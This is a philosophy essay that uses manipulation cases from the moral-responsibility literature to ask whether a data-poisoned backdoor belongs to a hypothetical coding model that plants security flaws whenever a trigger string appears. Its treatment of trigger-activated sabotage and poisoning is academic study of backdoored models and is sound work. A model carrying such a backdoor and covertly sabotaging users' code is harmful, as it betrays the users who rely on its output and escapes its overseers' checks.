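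The second condition is even harder for either model to meet. Mele says his most powerful cases involve people who worked to shape their characters and succeeded. Sally had earned the character that her manipulators destroyed. Late M's careful character was produced by its developer, so the attacker took nothing from M that M had earned. Someone who thinks Sally is innocent for this reason has no parallel reason to deny that the backdoor belongs to M.

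Mele's discussion of children suggests that an earned character may not be essential. Mickey is a very nice little boy who is just reaching the age at which he can be responsible for anything. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he is gleefully unkind to a playmate. Mickey wasn't responsible for his old values, so the second condition fails, but Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him, for three reasons. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his behaviour and adjusted it, which gave him a little control over what he valued. His new values are very unlike his old ones. And without the manipulators there was little chance he would have been unkind.

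The last two of these reasons also apply to Late M, at least for triggered requests. Only the last applies to Early M, which would not have planted flaws without the poison but had no old values for the new disposition to clash with.

It is less clear whether either model ever had Mickey's small measure of control. Suppose the developer let M write replies, scored them, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. M's behaviour would then have had consequences that shaped its later behaviour. But when Mele describes a child's early control, in a passage quoted in Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, he mentions the child's capacity to reflect on such consequences. This kind of training doesn't require M to reflect on anything.

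Cyr rejects the appeal to early control. He compares two small boys with the same abilities and the same values. Little Tony acquired his values in the ordinary way, while little Anton has just received his from manipulators. Neither has ever had enough control over his values to be responsible for them. Cyr finds it intuitive that if Tony can be responsible for what he does next, Anton can be too. Michael McKenna says it is "just dumb luck" which values a similar pair start with. If Cyr and McKenna are right, history makes little difference between agents who have never been responsible for what they are like, and it matters little that late M started out clean.

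### A clean past or a past of the right kind

Mele's four conditions all describe a past that excuses an agent. A negative historical condition like this requires only that the agent lack such a past. Other philosophers defend positive conditions, which require the agent to have had the right kind of past.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold the best-known positive view. According to them, an agent is responsible for an act only if the process that leads to it, which they call the mechanism, is her own. She makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. To do so, she must see herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world, and as a fair target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. She must also have formed these beliefs appropriately, based on her evidence. Children presumably acquire them over several years, partly by being scolded and thanked.

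M can write that a bug was its fault and that the user is right to be annoyed. Whether this counts as taking responsibility depends on what the statements are based on, and training on other people's apologies would be a poor substitute for evidence about itself. Even if M has taken responsibility for its ordinary coding, that might not cover the backdoor. On Fischer's view, as De Marco explains it, bypassing takes away an agent's freedom when it makes the process behind an act different in kind from any for which she has taken responsibility. To apply this to M, we would need to know whether its triggered code and its ordinary code come from the same kind of process, which we couldn't learn from the date of the poisoning.

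McKenna has proposed another positive condition. If an agent acts on a value that she can't shed at the time, she must have had an opportunity to assess it critically, endorse it and sustain it. De Marco (2021), in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, asks when this opportunity has to come. He imagines Jim, a high-school basketball star whose rivals hire a neuroscientist to implant a single, moderate liking for soccer. Jim tries the game, enjoys it, and after careful thought makes it his career. Many years later he signs a contract with a team that a brutal dictatorship uses for propaganda. Few people would excuse him because his love of soccer was implanted. This suggests that an opportunity after the manipulation can be enough.

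Early M went through all of post-training after the attacker had finished, but that time alone did not give it the chance Jim had to assess his disposition. Jim knew he liked soccer and had years to think about it. M's post-training data did not contain the string, and the training never exposed the backdoor to assessment.

Positive conditions awkwardly imply that nobody could be responsible for the very first thing they do. Mele tests this with instant agents, who come into existence with a complete psychology. One of them, Athena, appears by magic with many beliefs and values, any of which she can drop. Others, called "minutelings", are cloned human bodies that technicians keep unconscious for years and then give a copy of a real person's psychology, including matching false memories. Each then lives for at most a minute. Mele doesn't know whether Athena is possible or whether a minuteling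 would be responsible for its first decision. But he thinks such cases might be counterexamples to any positive condition, so he defends only a negative one. Ishtiyaque Haji, whose work with Stefaan Cuypers treats childhood and mature agency as separate stages, also allows that an agent may need no past at all, but if she has one, it must be of a certain sort.

The minuteling resembles a conversation with M more closely than any of the people in these stories do, though Mele writes about imaginary humans and doesn't draw this comparison. Each conversation begins with a full set of dispositions and no past actions, and may end within minutes. If the conversation owns M's dispositions, the contrast between early M and late M disappears, because no conversation in which the string will appear had begun when either attacker acted. Every such conversation starts with the backdoor in place, as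 Ernie starts with a nature that Diana has chosen for him. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* observes that bypassing views seem unable to explain why Ernie would lack responsibility, and they would have the same difficulty with conversations. Late M therefore has a better claim than early M to be a victim of bypassing only if the owner is something that outlasts a conversation, such as the weights or the character.

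### What would M say about the backdoor's origin?

In his account of autonomy, John Christman considers how an agent would react to learning where a trait came from. Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman adapted this account into a condition on full responsibility, which De Marco sets out in his paper on brain interventions. The agent must be competent, which includes being able to reflect critically and control herself. She is fully responsible for acting on a trait only if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting at length on the trait and its history, in a variety of conditions and without distortion. Feeling alienated here means feeling and judging that the trait has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

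Their example is Jane, who has devoted her life to relieving poverty. While she is under anaesthetic, a neurosurgeon turns her into a miser who is happy to be one. Jane feels no conflict when she refuses to help the needy. But if she would be alienated from her miserliness on learning how she acquired it, she isn't fully responsible for the refusals.

This test handles early M more easily than bypassing does, because it doesn't depend on whether M had any capacities when it was poisoned. We can imagine telling M, in a conversation without the string, that an outsider planted a tendency to sabotage its users. M would presumably condemn the tendency, and early M and late M would do so in the same words.

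The test requires a variety of conditions, though, and one of them might be a project that contains the string, where M's answer could be different. A defender of the test might reply that the string distorts M's reflection, but this assumes that the backdoor interferes with M's point of view, which the test was meant to establish.

De Marco raises a different objection with the case of Sadie, whose manipulators make her a miser like Jane and also weaken her dislike of having been manipulated this way. She can still repudiate her miserliness, but wouldn't if she learned the truth. She passes the test, yet seems no more responsible than Jane. An attacker could do the same to M by adding documents that made it indifferent to learning it had been poisoned. It would be odd if this extra step made the backdoor M's own. De Marco concludes that the test needs a further clause about bypassing. A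 structural theorist could reply that the extra step is what matters, since a model that knew everything and still accepted the backdoor would have different values from M.

### Carl's snacks and Judith's punch

If bypassing our judgement were enough to make a disposition foreign, we would own very few of our dispositions. De Marco notes that ordinary influences constantly change people's attitudes without engaging their judgement, and Mele rejects the claim that bypassing is enough.

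Cyr quotes the case Mele uses to make the point. Carl has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. He has a couple of medium-strength urges a day and gives in on about one day in ten, so he resists roughly nineteen out of twenty. A manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives him another urge of the same strength, and Carl eats a snack. The message bypassed his capacities for control, and he didn't consent to it. Mele still finds it plausible that Carl is responsible for eating this snack if he is responsible for eating the others.

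If each urge is about equally hard to resist, the extra one raises Carl's chance of snacking that day from about 10% to about 14%, whereas the trigger string makes M 475 times as likely to write a serious flaw. Carl also has long experience of resisting urges like this one, but nothing M ordinarily does resembles deliberate sabotage. Carl is more like a model whose trigger makes it slightly more prone to the ordinary bugs it already writes, and we would have little reason to call those extra bugs foreign to the model.

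Judith is more like M. Manipulators implant in her a very strong desire to punch her friend Jane in the face, and change nothing else about her. When she sees Jane the next day, she punches her. De Marco supposes that Judith doesn't do so freely, and asks how she could come to act freely on such a desire. Her other values are unchanged, so she can use them to judge the desire. If she considers it and is content to keep it, she can act on it freely. If she rejects it, she doesn't act on it freely until she has had a chance to change it or to learn to resist it reliably.

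M's careful character didn't come from the attacker either, so M could judge the backdoor by standards the attacker didn't set. As far as anyone can tell from its ordinary conduct, M would reject the backdoor, but it has had no chance to change it or practise resisting it. By De Marco's criteria, M would not be acting freely when it produced the triggered flaws, if it can act freely at all. This is the best historical argument that the backdoor isn't M's own. It applies to early M nearly as well as to late M, because it depends on whether M had a chance to deal with the disposition after getting it.

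An attacker may not need to implant a new desire. In De Marco's paper on deletion, Matt has worked hard to put his daughter before his own selfish wishes. Scientists erase his parental values and leave the selfish ones alone, and the next morning he borrows money for a car instead of for her education. The scientists didn't implant his wish for a car, but De Marco still thinks Matt is no more responsible than Paul. He argues that the important change is in the strength of Matt's selfish values relative to those that used to compete with them. Some backdoors might work like this. A model that complies with harmful requests only when a trigger appears may have had the ability all along, and the poisoning may only switch off its refusals. If De Marco is right, what the attacker did to the model matters in that case too.

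Cyr thinks these cases are better handled as a matter of degree. In a series of cases running from Carl's extra urge to a complete rewriting of his values, it is hard to see where his responsibility would suddenly vanish, and Cyr thinks it never does. On this view, people are less responsible the more their characters are a matter of luck. Manipulation makes Beth's character much more a matter of luck, which reduces her responsibility without removing it. This does little to separate M's two dispositions, because M had no more control over acquiring its careful habits than over acquiring the backdoor.

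### Talbert's case against looking back

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, rejects history-sensitive accounts and argues that blame responds to the ill will or disregard that people show in what they do. Suppose the brainwashed Beth deliberately injures Ann to hold back Ann's research. Beth has weighed Ann's interests against her own ambition and decided that Ann's count for less. If we tell Ann that she may not blame Beth, Talbert says, we ask her to treat the injury as though a wild animal had mauled her. On his view, how Beth came to have her ambition doesn't change what she did to Ann or why.

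Talbert also argues that Mele's view leads to a regress. Mele holds Chuck responsible partly because Chuck set out to make himself a wholehearted killer. Talbert replies that only someone who already found that life attractive would choose such a project, and Chuck didn't choose to find it attractive. If we must ask how Beth got her values, Talbert sees no principled reason not to ask how Chuck got the values that led him to his project.

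Mele can answer the regress because he denies that people must be responsible for some part of what they are like before they can be responsible for an act. If that were required, no child could ever become a responsible agent. His negative condition requires only that Chuck lack the kind of past that excuses, wherever his first preferences came from. Talbert can still ask why Sally's past excuses her when Chuck's equally unchosen beginnings do not excuse him. Mele answers that Sally was responsible for her good character, which the manipulators erased. This is a reasonable answer about Sally, but Mele couldn't give it about M.

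Talbert doesn't think every manipulated person is to blame. He excuses the brainwashed soldiers in the Cold War thriller *The Manchurian Candidate* because their conditioning produces words and movements without involving their values. He also borrows Warren Quinn's example of a state that made Quinn turn on any radio he saw, although he didn't want to hear anything and saw nothing good in having the radio on. Talbert calls this an urge rather than a desire, because a desire involves seeing something in favour of what one does. People who act on an overwhelming urge may be blameless, but manipulation isn't the reason, since a brain tumour that produced the same urge would excuse them equally well.

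Talbert doubts that anyone could make a person commit a crime by implanting one isolated desire, without also changing what the person counts as a reason. That may be true of people, but researchers have repeatedly made language models behave very differently under one narrow condition while leaving their ordinary behaviour mostly unchanged. So M, like Quinn's radio-lover, might have a powerful tendency that is connected to nothing it treats as worth doing. The backdoor would then not be a value by Mele's own definition, which requires both being motivated toward something and believing it to be good.

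The string might instead change what M counts as a reason, so that for the length of a task it treats its user's security as something to undermine. On Talbert's view, it would then be much more plausible that the flaws are M's own, regardless of who poisoned the data or when. To choose between these possibilities, we would have to find out how the backdoor works in the model as it is now. Training records could show which model was early M and which was late M, but the backdoor would work the same way in both because they have the same weights.

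## If poisoning disowns the backdoor, does training disown everything else?

Asking how M came by its dispositions leads to three tempting claims that can't all be true:

- If M had no say in acquiring a disposition, the disposition is not M's own.
- M had no say in acquiring either the backdoor or its careful habits.
- M's careful habits are its own.

A historical test strict enough to exclude the backdoor seems to exclude the rest of M's character too. We can call this the overreach problem. One response is to accept that none of M's dispositions are its own. Anyone who wants to exclude only the backdoor has to find some other difference between it and M's other dispositions.

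### Hakli and Mäkelä's robots

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually pick a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion or the ability to suffer. Hakli and Mäkelä point out that roboticists can always promise to engineer the missing capacity into the next generation. So they grant robots all the capacities and argue from history instead:

1. Suppose engineers build robots that are conscious, have emotions, and adopt the values they judge to be best supported by reasons.
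2. Such a robot can learn, but it needs some goal before it can start, because otherwise nothing would motivate it to do anything. A robot that learns by trial and error, for example, needs a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes.
3. Its designers therefore have to build in at least one goal, and that goal guides whatever the robot learns later.
4. The robot can't shed this goal and did not arrange to have it. In Mele's terms the goal is compelled, so the robot doesn't hold it authentically.
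5. This undermines the robot's responsibility for any act rooted in the goal.

Hakli and Mäkelä first argued against holding companies and other groups responsible, since a group's members set its purpose and keep controlling what it does. Robots eventually act without anyone's continuous control, so that argument doesn't fully apply to them, and the case against robot responsibility has to rest on the robots' history. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2019) defends the same conclusion. Hakli adds, in the announcement of a talk listed by FCAI, a Finnish centre for AI research, that AI research can be responsible but AI agents cannot.

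An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of shaping matters. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to reflect, gives up nearly everything he has stood for, and becomes a peace activist. They think a robot couldn't shed its built-in goals this way.

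But the son must have had something to reflect with, presumably some concern about suffering or need to respect himself that he never chose and couldn't have dropped. Hakli and Mäkelä also accept Mele's view that compulsion doesn't have to come from an agent, so a drive that evolution gave the son could be compelled too. If people can be responsible despite having a few compelled drives, it is unclear why a single built-in goal should keep a robot from being responsible.

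The answer may depend on how narrow the designed goal is. A robot built only to fill boxes has little room to become anything else, but one built to find out what is worth doing and do it might have a great deal. Someone who likens design to covert manipulation could therefore still accept that a loose enough design leaves room for responsibility, though it is hard to say how loose it would have to be.

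The step about built-in goals doesn't fit M well. Pretraining scores a model on its predictions, but the scoring is part of the training procedure, and M doesn't seem to be pursuing a score when it helps a user fix a bug. But the argument doesn't need that step, since M can't shed its careful habits or its backdoor. Someone who accepts the argument can conclude that the backdoor isn't M's own, but they must conclude the same about M's careful habits.

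Even if the argument succeeds, M's conduct might still be attributable to it in Watson's sense. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) compare a human taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Travis, the driver, cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive around the man, stopping would take time and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, the self-driving taxi, has profit as its main goal and does the same for the same reasons. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber's conduct, like Travis's, shows a lack of good will, because it is partly explained by Tesber's lack of any desire for what is right or good. They think this warrants disapproval of Tesber but does not imply that it deserves punishment.

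Tesber presumably got its goal from whoever built it. If the goal can still be Tesber's own, then M's warnings to its users could express good will even though M never chose to have any. By the same reasoning, M's lack of choice is no reason to deny that the backdoor also expresses something about M.

### Who designed M?

Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) examines the idea behind the argument about robots, that designing an agent always deprives it of the autonomy it needs to be responsible. Gudmunsen calls this the Design Hypothesis. The paper defines designing as intentionally making or modifying physical material so that the resulting system has a function, and it counts all artificial systems as designed, including those that learn.

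Some modifications are too minor to count as design. A scientist who changes one gene in a zygote to make the resulting person resistant to cancer hasn't designed that person, because the change explains so little of what the person later does. Dog breeders came closer to designing dogs, since their work explains most of how dogs behave.

By this standard the developer designed M, and the attacker probably did not. M's role as a coding assistant explains nearly everything it does, while the poisoned documents explain its behavior in one request out of 10,000. Gudmunsen also distinguishes losing autonomy locally, over a small share of one's acts, from losing it globally. If design takes autonomy away, the developer took it from M almost everywhere, and the attacker took it at most where the string appears. The worry about design is therefore more serious for M's careful character than for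 its backdoor, which is the opposite of what one would need to disown only the backdoor.

Gudmunsen rejects the Design Hypothesis but doesn't accept that origins are irrelevant. Philosophers who think they are irrelevant can appeal to Bernie, whom *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes as exactly like Ernie except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. They can argue that if Bernie is responsible for what he does at thirty, Ernie must be too. A historical account has to identify a relevant difference between the two men.

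On Gudmunsen's account, an agent isn't autonomous over an act if the act's causal source is something another agent did. The causal source is the earlier factor most robustly connected to the act, which means roughly the one whose connection to it would hold up best if other circumstances were different. By this standard, most design undermines autonomy, even when the designer didn't intend to. A designer might avoid this by leaving the agent's character to chance or to an evolutionary process, and Gudmunsen thinks evolution is the more practical option.

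The attacker's tampering is a strong candidate for the causal source of M's triggered flaws. M plants them whenever the string is present, regardless of the user, programming language or project, and it wouldn't do so without the poisoned documents. But the developer's post-training is also a strong candidate for the source of M's warnings about insecure habits, because a developer who rewarded quick and careless answers would have produced a careless M. M's knowledge of sound code comes from so many programmers that no single person's act stands out. Those programmers are still other agents, so tracing M's knowledge to them doesn't make it M's own. On this condition, the backdoor is the clearest case of something foreign to M, but that doesn't make the rest of M's character its own.

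### What a designer would have to do

In the 2025 article *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen argues, against Hakli and Mäkelä, that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Gudmunsen surveys philosophers' replies to cases of designed people and finds that each reply can support designing responsible agents, but that some constrain the designer much more than others.

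Applying some positions from the debate about people to M gives a sense of how much the constraints might differ. A hard-liner who holds Ernie responsible doesn't care where an agent's character came from. On this view, M's developer would need to give M the right capacities, which might be extremely difficult, but M's history would add no further difficulty.

On Fischer and Ravizza's view, a designer couldn't install everything, because the agent has to take responsibility on the basis of evidence. The developer would have to let the model act and learn from how people respond. This could favour M's careful habits over the backdoor, because during development people can respond to those habits but don't see the backdoor operate.

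The condition about causal sources is the hardest for a company to accept, because it requires the designer to give up control over which values the agent ends up with. A company that sells coding assistants has good reason to keep that control. A model whose values came from simulated evolution might be more autonomous than M, but also much less safe to sell.

### Mark and the four thousand

Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful" follows a man who has to build a self out of other people's preferences. In *Carving a Life from Legacy*, Cyr (2018) uses the story to defend structural accounts of free will.

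When Mark is twelve, a brain tumour makes him almost completely happy. Treatment gets rid of the tumour, but brain damage leaves him miserable for nearly two decades. Dr Durrani then fills the damaged region with an artificial network based on the brains of four thousand dead men. Mark wakes up liking everything. He finds everyone beautiful and rates all music at 18 out of 20 or higher. Software later lets him adjust his preferences with an imaginary slider, and he uses it to make himself crave fruit rather than junk food. He also turns off his interest in other people for a week, then turns it back on when Julia walks into the bookshop where he works, and falls in love with her. He eventually tells her everything, and she leaves him because she doesn't want a relationship with "4,000 dead men".

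Mark worries that it wasn't really he who chose Julia. By the end of the story he thinks he is in much the same position as anyone else, since everyone has to make a life out of what ancestors and chance left them. Cyr turns this thought into an argument. Everyone began to exist at some point and had no control over what they were like at the start. So if people ever act freely, their first free acts must come from a character they had no control over, and lacking this control can't be enough to make someone unfree.

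Cyr concludes that brainwashed people can act freely too, though with less control, as a novice tennis player has less control over her serve than an expert. The same goes for artificial intelligences. On Frankfurt's early account, people act freely when they are moved by a desire they want to be moved by. Cyr thinks that if an artificial system met this condition, having been made by somebody wouldn't make it any less free. Unlike Mark, victims of covert manipulation don't know where their preferences came from. Cyr doesn't think this rules out their acting freely, because ordinary people can't trace the origins of most of their preferences either.

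This solves the overreach problem by rejecting the claim that a disposition isn't M's own if M had no say in acquiring it. M's careful habits can then belong to M. But M's lack of say also no longer counts against its owning the backdoor.

Mark's story also suggests that M may be missing a part in shaping its own preferences. Pretraining produces something like Durrani's network, a blend of a great many people that could develop in many directions. Durrani tells Mark that he will pare the network down to a version of his own, and Mark does so, one preference at a time. M's developer did the paring for M. Mark's first adjustments came from preferences he hadn't chosen, but they shaped the preferences behind his later ones. By contrast, nothing M does in a conversation changes its weights.

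### Approval after the fact

M rejects sabotage when users ask about it. If they ask about its careful habits, M explains how insecure code hurts people and says it would keep the habits if it had the choice. Perhaps M has made these habits its own by approving of them, whatever their origin, and has disowned the backdoor by condemning it.

M's approval of its habits comes from the same post-training as the habits themselves, so it adds little to the case that they are M's own. If the developer had also trained M to say that its values are its own, M's saying so would add nothing. People also judge their values by standards they partly inherited, but their judgement can change what they value, as it did for the soldier's son. De Marco concludes that a correct historical view of responsibility must account for an agent's control over her mental life. Approving of a habit one could not change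 involves very little control.

M's approval of its careful habits would count for more if it had helped shape them. Suppose M's developer had collected M's criticisms of its own draft answers and trained it further on the answers that survived. M's careful habits would then have gone through something like reflection, and might have changed as a result. The backdoor would not have, because no draft involved the trigger string. This would be a real difference between the histories of the two dispositions, since a model could have exactly the same weights without having gone through the process. By contrast, the claim that M *would* approve of its careful habits if someone asked is about what M is like now.

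### Reasons in the training data

A child whose parents explain why hitting hurts doesn't choose her values any more than Beth chooses hers. But the parents, unlike Beth's brainwashers, appeal to the child's understanding. If post-training is more like explaining and poisoning is more like brainwashing, M could own its careful habits without having chosen them, and the difference between those habits and the backdoor would also be historical.

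The comparison with parents is strained. A child can ask her parents for their reasons, and they may change their minds. Training adjusts M's weights without consulting its judgement, whether the data are the developer's dialogues or the attacker's documents.

The difference might instead lie in what the documents contain. Dialogues that explain why a shortcut is dangerous could teach M to connect caution with reasons, and to be cautious in situations the dialogues never mention. A poisoned document that only pairs a string with a flaw doesn't teach M any reasons. But if a developer trained M on thousands of bare examples of good code, and an attacker filled the poisoned documents with arguments that certain users deserve to have their software sabotaged, then by this standard the backdoor would be more M's own than its good coding habits.

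Someone who finds that result absurd may be responding to how M's dispositions work now. M might leave out a warning when a user explains that the code is a classroom exercise, but still plant flaws whenever the string is present, no matter what the user explains. That difference could exist however M learned the two habits, so it isn't a difference in their history.

### Which disposition is the intruder?

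Judith's implanted desire to punch her friend clashes with values she already had. Late M's backdoor likewise clashes with the carefulness the model had before the attacker poisoned it, so the backdoor naturally seems foreign to the model.

In early M, the backdoor came first. If the earlier disposition is more the model's own, then M's careful habits are the foreign addition, and hardly anyone who wants to disown the backdoor would accept that. A defender could say that only earlier *values* count, and that a tendency in the weights isn't a value until the model has a character. But then early M had no earlier values for the backdoor to conflict with, so the order of events can't show whether the backdoor belongs to M.

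The alternative is to ignore the order and say that the backdoor conflicts with the rest of M as it is now. This applies equally to early M and late M, but it is no longer a claim about history. It also doesn't show whether the carefulness or the sabotage is M's own, because each conflicts with the other to the same degree.

One reason to favour the careful habits over the backdoor is that they appear in many forms, including M's code, its warnings and what it says about itself, while the backdoor produces one kind of flaw. We could discover this difference even if the developer had lost every record of M's training. It is a better reason than the fact that M behaves carefully on almost all of its requests, which depends on how often the string turns up. If a company where every project contained the string installed M, M would plant flaws in 95% of its responses there, without any change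 in its weights.

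## Does it matter whether an adversary, the developer or an accident installed it?

Early M and late M differ in when the poison reached them. We can also keep the timing fixed and change who was behind it. Suppose there are four copies of M, each with a backdoor that came from its pretraining data:

- The outsider's copy is the original M. A stranger put poisoned documents on the open web, and the developer collected them along with everything else.
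- The developer's copy comes from a company that wanted a way into some of its customers' software. Its managers had the documents added to the data.
- The insider's copy comes from an honest company with one dishonest engineer, who slipped the documents in without telling anyone.
- The accidental copy has no villain. The string is the name of an old software library, and the people who wrote tutorials for that library happened to make subtle security mistakes.

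Suppose also that the documents are word for word the same in all four cases, because the people who wanted a backdoor copied the innocent tutorials. Early M and late M needed an enormous coincidence to end up with identical weights, but the models in these four cases don't. Training is a calculation, so if the same documents go in at the same points and nothing else about the procedure differs, the same weights come out, whoever supplied the documents and for whatever reason.

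A structural account must therefore treat the four copies alike. So must a bypassing view, because training changed the weights by the same steps each time. Anyone who thinks the backdoor belongs to one copy but not another must hold that the installer's identity or intentions matter in themselves. Manipulator-focused views make this kind of claim about people.

### Natalie and the storm

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, by De Marco and Cyr, discusses Natalie, who is as kind as Sally was before the psychologists changed her. One night an electromagnetic storm alters Natalie's values in much the same way. She wakes up, thinks it over and kills her neighbour. De Marco and Cyr expect many people to excuse Natalie as well as Sally.

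A bypassing view can explain this, because the storm bypassed Natalie's capacities to assess and revise her values, just as the psychologists bypassed Sally's. A manipulator-focused view can't, since nobody manipulated Natalie, and its defenders often accept that she is responsible. Ernie's case favors the manipulator-focused view, because Diana planned what he would do, but he had no capacities for her to bypass.

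The accidental copy of M is in Natalie's position. Someone who holds a manipulator-focused view can call the backdoor foreign to the other three copies, but has to treat the accidental backdoor like anything else M picked up from the web. This is surprising because a user who opened the same project with each copy would get the same flawed code.

Most of these views are about why a victim is less free or less responsible, which isn't quite the same as why a disposition isn't hers. They also differ a good deal over which features of a manipulator matter.

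### What the installer intended

Robyn Repko Waller emphasises the manipulator's intention. On her view, a person deserves less blame or praise for an act if another agent intended them to do it and brought it about by intervening, and the person didn't deliberately get that agent to intend it.

The outsider, the developer and the insider all intended M to plant flaws, and it does. If M can deserve blame at all, their three copies deserve less than the accidental copy. But the developer also intended M to write sound code and trained it to do so, so M also deserves less credit for its careful work.

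De Marco and Cyr object that even a friend's suggestion meets Waller's conditions. If a friend tells Carl that he is cranky and should have a chocolate bar, and he has one, then on her conditions he is less to blame for eating it. Waller says the reduction may be very small, but De Marco and Cyr find nothing in her conditions that would make it larger for Ernie than for Carl. The problem is worse for a coding assistant, since users intend nearly everything M writes and bring it about by asking.

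Manipulators can also change the wrong person. In one of De Marco and Cyr's variations, the psychologists mean to manipulate a woman called Hallie but have the wrong address and change Sally instead. Sally kills George, which the psychologists never intended. She seems no guiltier than she did in the original story, but on Waller's view she no longer has any excuse.

Something similar could easily happen to M, because a stranger who leaves documents on the open web doesn't choose which company collects them. If the stranger was targeting a rival's model, nobody intended M to do anything, and Waller's view would treat the outsider's copy like the accidental one. If the stranger wanted to corrupt whichever models picked up the documents, the intention would cover M. It is hard to believe that whether M owns its backdoor depends on which models the stranger had in mind.

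Eric Christian Barnes connects freedom with creativity, and thinks an agent is fully free in doing something only if there is a nearby possible situation in which he acts in a way that his community hasn't communicated to him. Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she shaped him directly, though De Marco and Cyr don't see how altering a zygote communicates anything. A poisoned document more plausibly communicates something, since it is a text. But M learned nearly everything from texts, including the dialogues that the developer supplied to teach it good habits, so Barnes's condition may also rule out full freedom when M acts on those habits.

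Marcela Herdova argues that Ernie is Diana's tool. She lists typical marks of being someone's tool, which together can reduce or remove a person's responsibility:

- The manipulator makes the person act in certain ways, secretly and without consent.
- The manipulator has a stake in the result.
- The person wouldn't have acted this way without the manipulator.
- The person would have acted differently if the manipulator had wanted something else.
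- The manipulator goes around the person's reason, or arranges it to suit the plan.
- The influence runs in only one direction.

Companies build coding assistants to be tools, so several of these marks also fit M's ordinary work. Secrecy fits the backdoor much better than it fits M's careful habits. But De Marco and Cyr point out that Carl has nearly all of these marks when a manipulator flashes snack messages at him, while Sally has few of them when she kills someone the psychologists never had in mind.

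### The best explanation of the flaws

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, like Gudmunsen, look for the causal source of an act, which is the earlier factor most strongly connected to it. They hold that an agent is fully responsible only if this source lies in her own psychology.

According to De Marco and Cyr, a stronger connection is both more reliable and more stable. A connection is more reliable when changes in the cause better predict changes in the effect. A champion's decision about where to aim predicts where her dart will land, while a beginner's doesn't. A connection is more stable when it holds under a wider range of circumstances. For example, a shot to the heart kills in many situations where a doctor could save someone shot in the leg.

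Diana's planning makes the outcome more stable. Suppose Ernie is about to carry out his decision when his sister texts that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets what he was doing. He would not act on his decision, but Diana would have foreseen the text and made a different zygote.

The outsider is not much like Diana. Successful tampering is robustly connected to M's flaws, but the outsider's decision to tamper is less so. The outsider may not have to guess how large M will be, since the same small number of poisoned documents worked at every model size that Souly and colleagues tried. But M would have been clean if the developer had collected its data a month earlier, or if a filter had caught the documents.

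The developer controls the data, can test whether the backdoor works, and can start again if it doesn't. On Deery and Nahmias's view, this makes the developer's copy the clearest case of flaws whose source is outside the model. The outsider's copy may be closer to the accidental copy than to the developer's.

De Marco and Cyr argue that a manipulator's skill shouldn't make so much difference. In their example, a novice neurosurgeon tries to turn kind Nelida into a killer and succeeds by pure luck. Most of his later patients die on the operating table, and one survivor ends up obsessed with petting penguins. Because his success was a fluke, Nelida's own decision is more strongly connected to the murder she commits than his surgery is, which makes her its source. Yet she seems just as innocent as Sally. If the surgeon's luck doesn't make Nelida more blameworthy, a clumsy attacker shouldn't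 make the backdoor more M's own than a skilled attacker would.

In another pair of cases, Mac is driving a truck that carries a machine for rewriting people's values by radio. He hits a rumble strip, his coffee cup falls on the button, and the signal changes the values of Claudia, who is asleep on the bus beside him. She goes home and kills her neighbour. In one version Mac had no plans for her. In the other he would have used the machine on her at her house if the cup hadn't fallen. Deery and Nahmias's account seems to make Claudia the source of the killing in the first version and Mac its source in the second, although the same accident changed her both times. Similarly, an attacker who did nothing might be the source of the accidental copy's flaws if the attacker was ready to plant the same backdoor the following week.

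M's skill at coding adds a complication. De Marco and Cyr describe an objection by Tierney and Glick, who imagine a mob boss ordering a murder and leaving the details to a hitman. The boss's decision is more stably connected to the death, but the hitman's is a better guide to when and how it happens, so neither connection is stronger in both ways. Like the boss, an attacker who plants M's backdoor settles that triggered projects will get a flaw, and M works out which flaw suits the project.

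Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that determinism doesn't make perfect prediction possible in a world with laws like ours. According to De Marco and Cyr, they also hold that a manipulator who can't predict perfectly can't form the kind of intention that the argument against compatibilism requires. Nobody who poisons a model can predict perfectly, so nobody who does so would meet this requirement. De Marco and Cyr reply that people often carry out long-term plans, and control one another, without predicting everything.

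### Who is still watching?

Gideon Yaffe compares two people who grow up shut in a dark room and become completely docile, one because a captor wants someone who will never rebel against the monarch and the other through bad luck. If the captive began to grow rebellious, the captor would notice and correct it, whereas an unlucky person who did so would simply turn out differently. Yaffe concludes that the captor, unlike bad luck, limits how the victim can come to respond to reasons, so that "fewer lives are available" to the victim.

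De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator online if he keeps monitoring his victim, is ready to intervene again, and would fairly reliably succeed. An offline manipulator acts once and then does nothing more. The psychologists who changed Sally are offline, and if they died as soon as they finished, what she does next would be the same.

The outsider is usually offline too, and can't repair the backdoor if later training weakens it. The insider might monitor M for as long as the job lasts. Nobody installed the accidental copy. But a developer has a strong reason to stay online, because it wants its product to keep working. A developer that tests each new version of M and retrains any that has become careless limits how M can turn out much more than the outsider does.

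On Yaffe's view, this makes the developer the more troubling influence, even if it is honest. In the outsider's copy, the developer monitors M's careful habits and would restore them if they slipped, but nobody maintains the backdoor. The careful habits are like the captive's docility, and the backdoor is more like the docility of the person who was only unlucky. This is nearly the opposite of showing that the backdoor alone is foreign to M. In the developer's copy, the company might also maintain the backdoor, by checking after each update that it still works.

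This conclusion applies to the developer even if its motives are good. Yaffe allows that a robotic tutor could do the relevant tracking without any intentions, so an automatic system that tests and retrains M presumably could too.

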